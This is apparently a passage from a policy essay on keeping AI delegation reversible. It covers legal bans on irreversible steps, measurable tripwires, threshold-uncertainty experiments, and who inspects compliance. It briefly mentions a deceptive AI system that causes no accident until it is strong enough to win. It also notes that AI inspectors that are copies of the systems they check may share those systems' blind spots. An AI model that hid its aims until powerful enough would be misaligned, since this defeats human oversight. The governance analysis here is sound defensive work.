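Confidence in drawing the line in advance is low for the spread of a self-replicating system and for three gradual changes: mass automation, the loss of a profession's last teachers and the reshaping of a generation's values. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that governments would find it hardest to cooperate on the gradual changes, because nobody knows where the threshold lies.

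### Bans by name and tripwires

Legislators can forbid some steps by name because each is a recognisable act: giving AI systems the vote, replacing human soldiers with AI ones, releasing a system that can sustain itself, launching self-copying probes, or handing world government to AI, as in the AI 2040 scenario. They don't need to know the consequences in detail. For most of these steps, the fact that nobody could count on reversing them is reason enough to forbid them.

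Publishing a model's weights is harder to classify. The act is definite and permanent, but it is harmless if the model is weak. Legislators could forbid publication once a model passes an agreed test, such as finding defended machines on its own and copying itself onto them. The test would be a tripwire, meaning a measurable condition set in advance that triggers a stop or a review.

Economic delegation, lost skills and changed values need tripwires throughout. Delegation could be measured by how long a ministry would need to take its work back, estimated from drills. Skills could be measured by the number of qualified teachers, or by how well recent trainees do on tests without help. For values, scheduled elections or comparisons between regions could trigger a review, but they couldn't justify an automatic stop.

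A tripwire has to go off early enough for people to stop in time. Suppose a law requires a ministry to be able to take its work back from AI within 24 months, and the time needed rises by half a month every month as the ministry delegates more. If inspectors measure that time every six months and stopping further delegation takes another six, up to a year can pass between crossing the tripwire and stopping. The time needed could rise by six months in that year, so the tripwire should be at 18 months. If inspectors can underestimate the time needed by three months, it should be at 15.

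A vague warning may achieve very little. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play a similar game over ten rounds. Most groups knew only that they had to contribute somewhere between $0 and $240 to avoid a loss. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others learned that it was between $108 and $132. Judged against a threshold of $120, 30 percent of the groups that got no warning would have avoided the loss, compared with 40 percent of those given the wider range and 70 percent of those given the narrower one. When groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120, 90 percent succeeded. There were only ten groups of each kind, so the apparent benefit of the narrower range could be chance. But it fits Barrett and Dannenberg's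 finding that people respond when uncertainty is small but not when it is large. A warning that the ministry needs 19 months and the law allows 18 is more useful than a warning that the ministry is becoming dependent on AI.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, argue that waiting for an accident is a poor plan for winning a ban on advanced AI. Companies can explain away a small accident as a fixable fault, a huge one may come too late, and a deceptive system may cause none until it is strong enough to win. They would rather use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI to win a ban, and suggest that supporters of a ban might even oppose measures that slow automation. That strategy is dangerous for reversibility because it speeds up economic delegation in the hope that people will rebel before it becomes permanent, but in Kulveit and colleagues' model wages don't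 fall until most of the automation has already happened.

### Who would judge?

Somebody has to decide whether a ministry has passed its drill and whether a model is too capable to publish. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A small council can quickly tighten the rules when the technology changes, but it can also quickly loosen them, and these two countries have the most to gain from advanced AI. Including governments without leading AI companies would make the council slower but harder to capture.

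Collingridge distrusted experts who worked for the organisations whose technology they assessed. Genus and Stirling give the example of the leading expert on lead pollution in the 1930s, whose findings set a safety limit that turned out to be wrong. AI makes this problem worse, because the judges may depend on the technology as well as on the companies that sell it. An inspectorate that had to check millions of firms would be tempted to use AI for most of the work. If a human inspector and an AI inspector each miss one failure in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the human simply accepts the AI's findings, they will together miss one in ten. If the AI inspector is a copy of the system it is checking, it may share that system's blind spots and miss more.

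The best protection is a test whose result people can see. If a tax office switches off its AI systems for a week, taxpayers will notice whether it still answers letters and pays refunds. Some judgements can't be checked this way. For example, one of the draft treaty's conditions for lifting its restrictions is an established consensus that methods of controlling superintelligence work. If AI systems had done most of the research by then, the experts might be able to check it only by asking other AI systems.

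The inspectorate should therefore have to pass the test it sets for everyone else. Every year it could do a sample of its inspections without AI and compare the results with its usual ones. If it could no longer do this, nobody could tell whether the firms it had approved could still go back to working without AI. The law should then forbid further delegation until the inspectors had recovered their skills.
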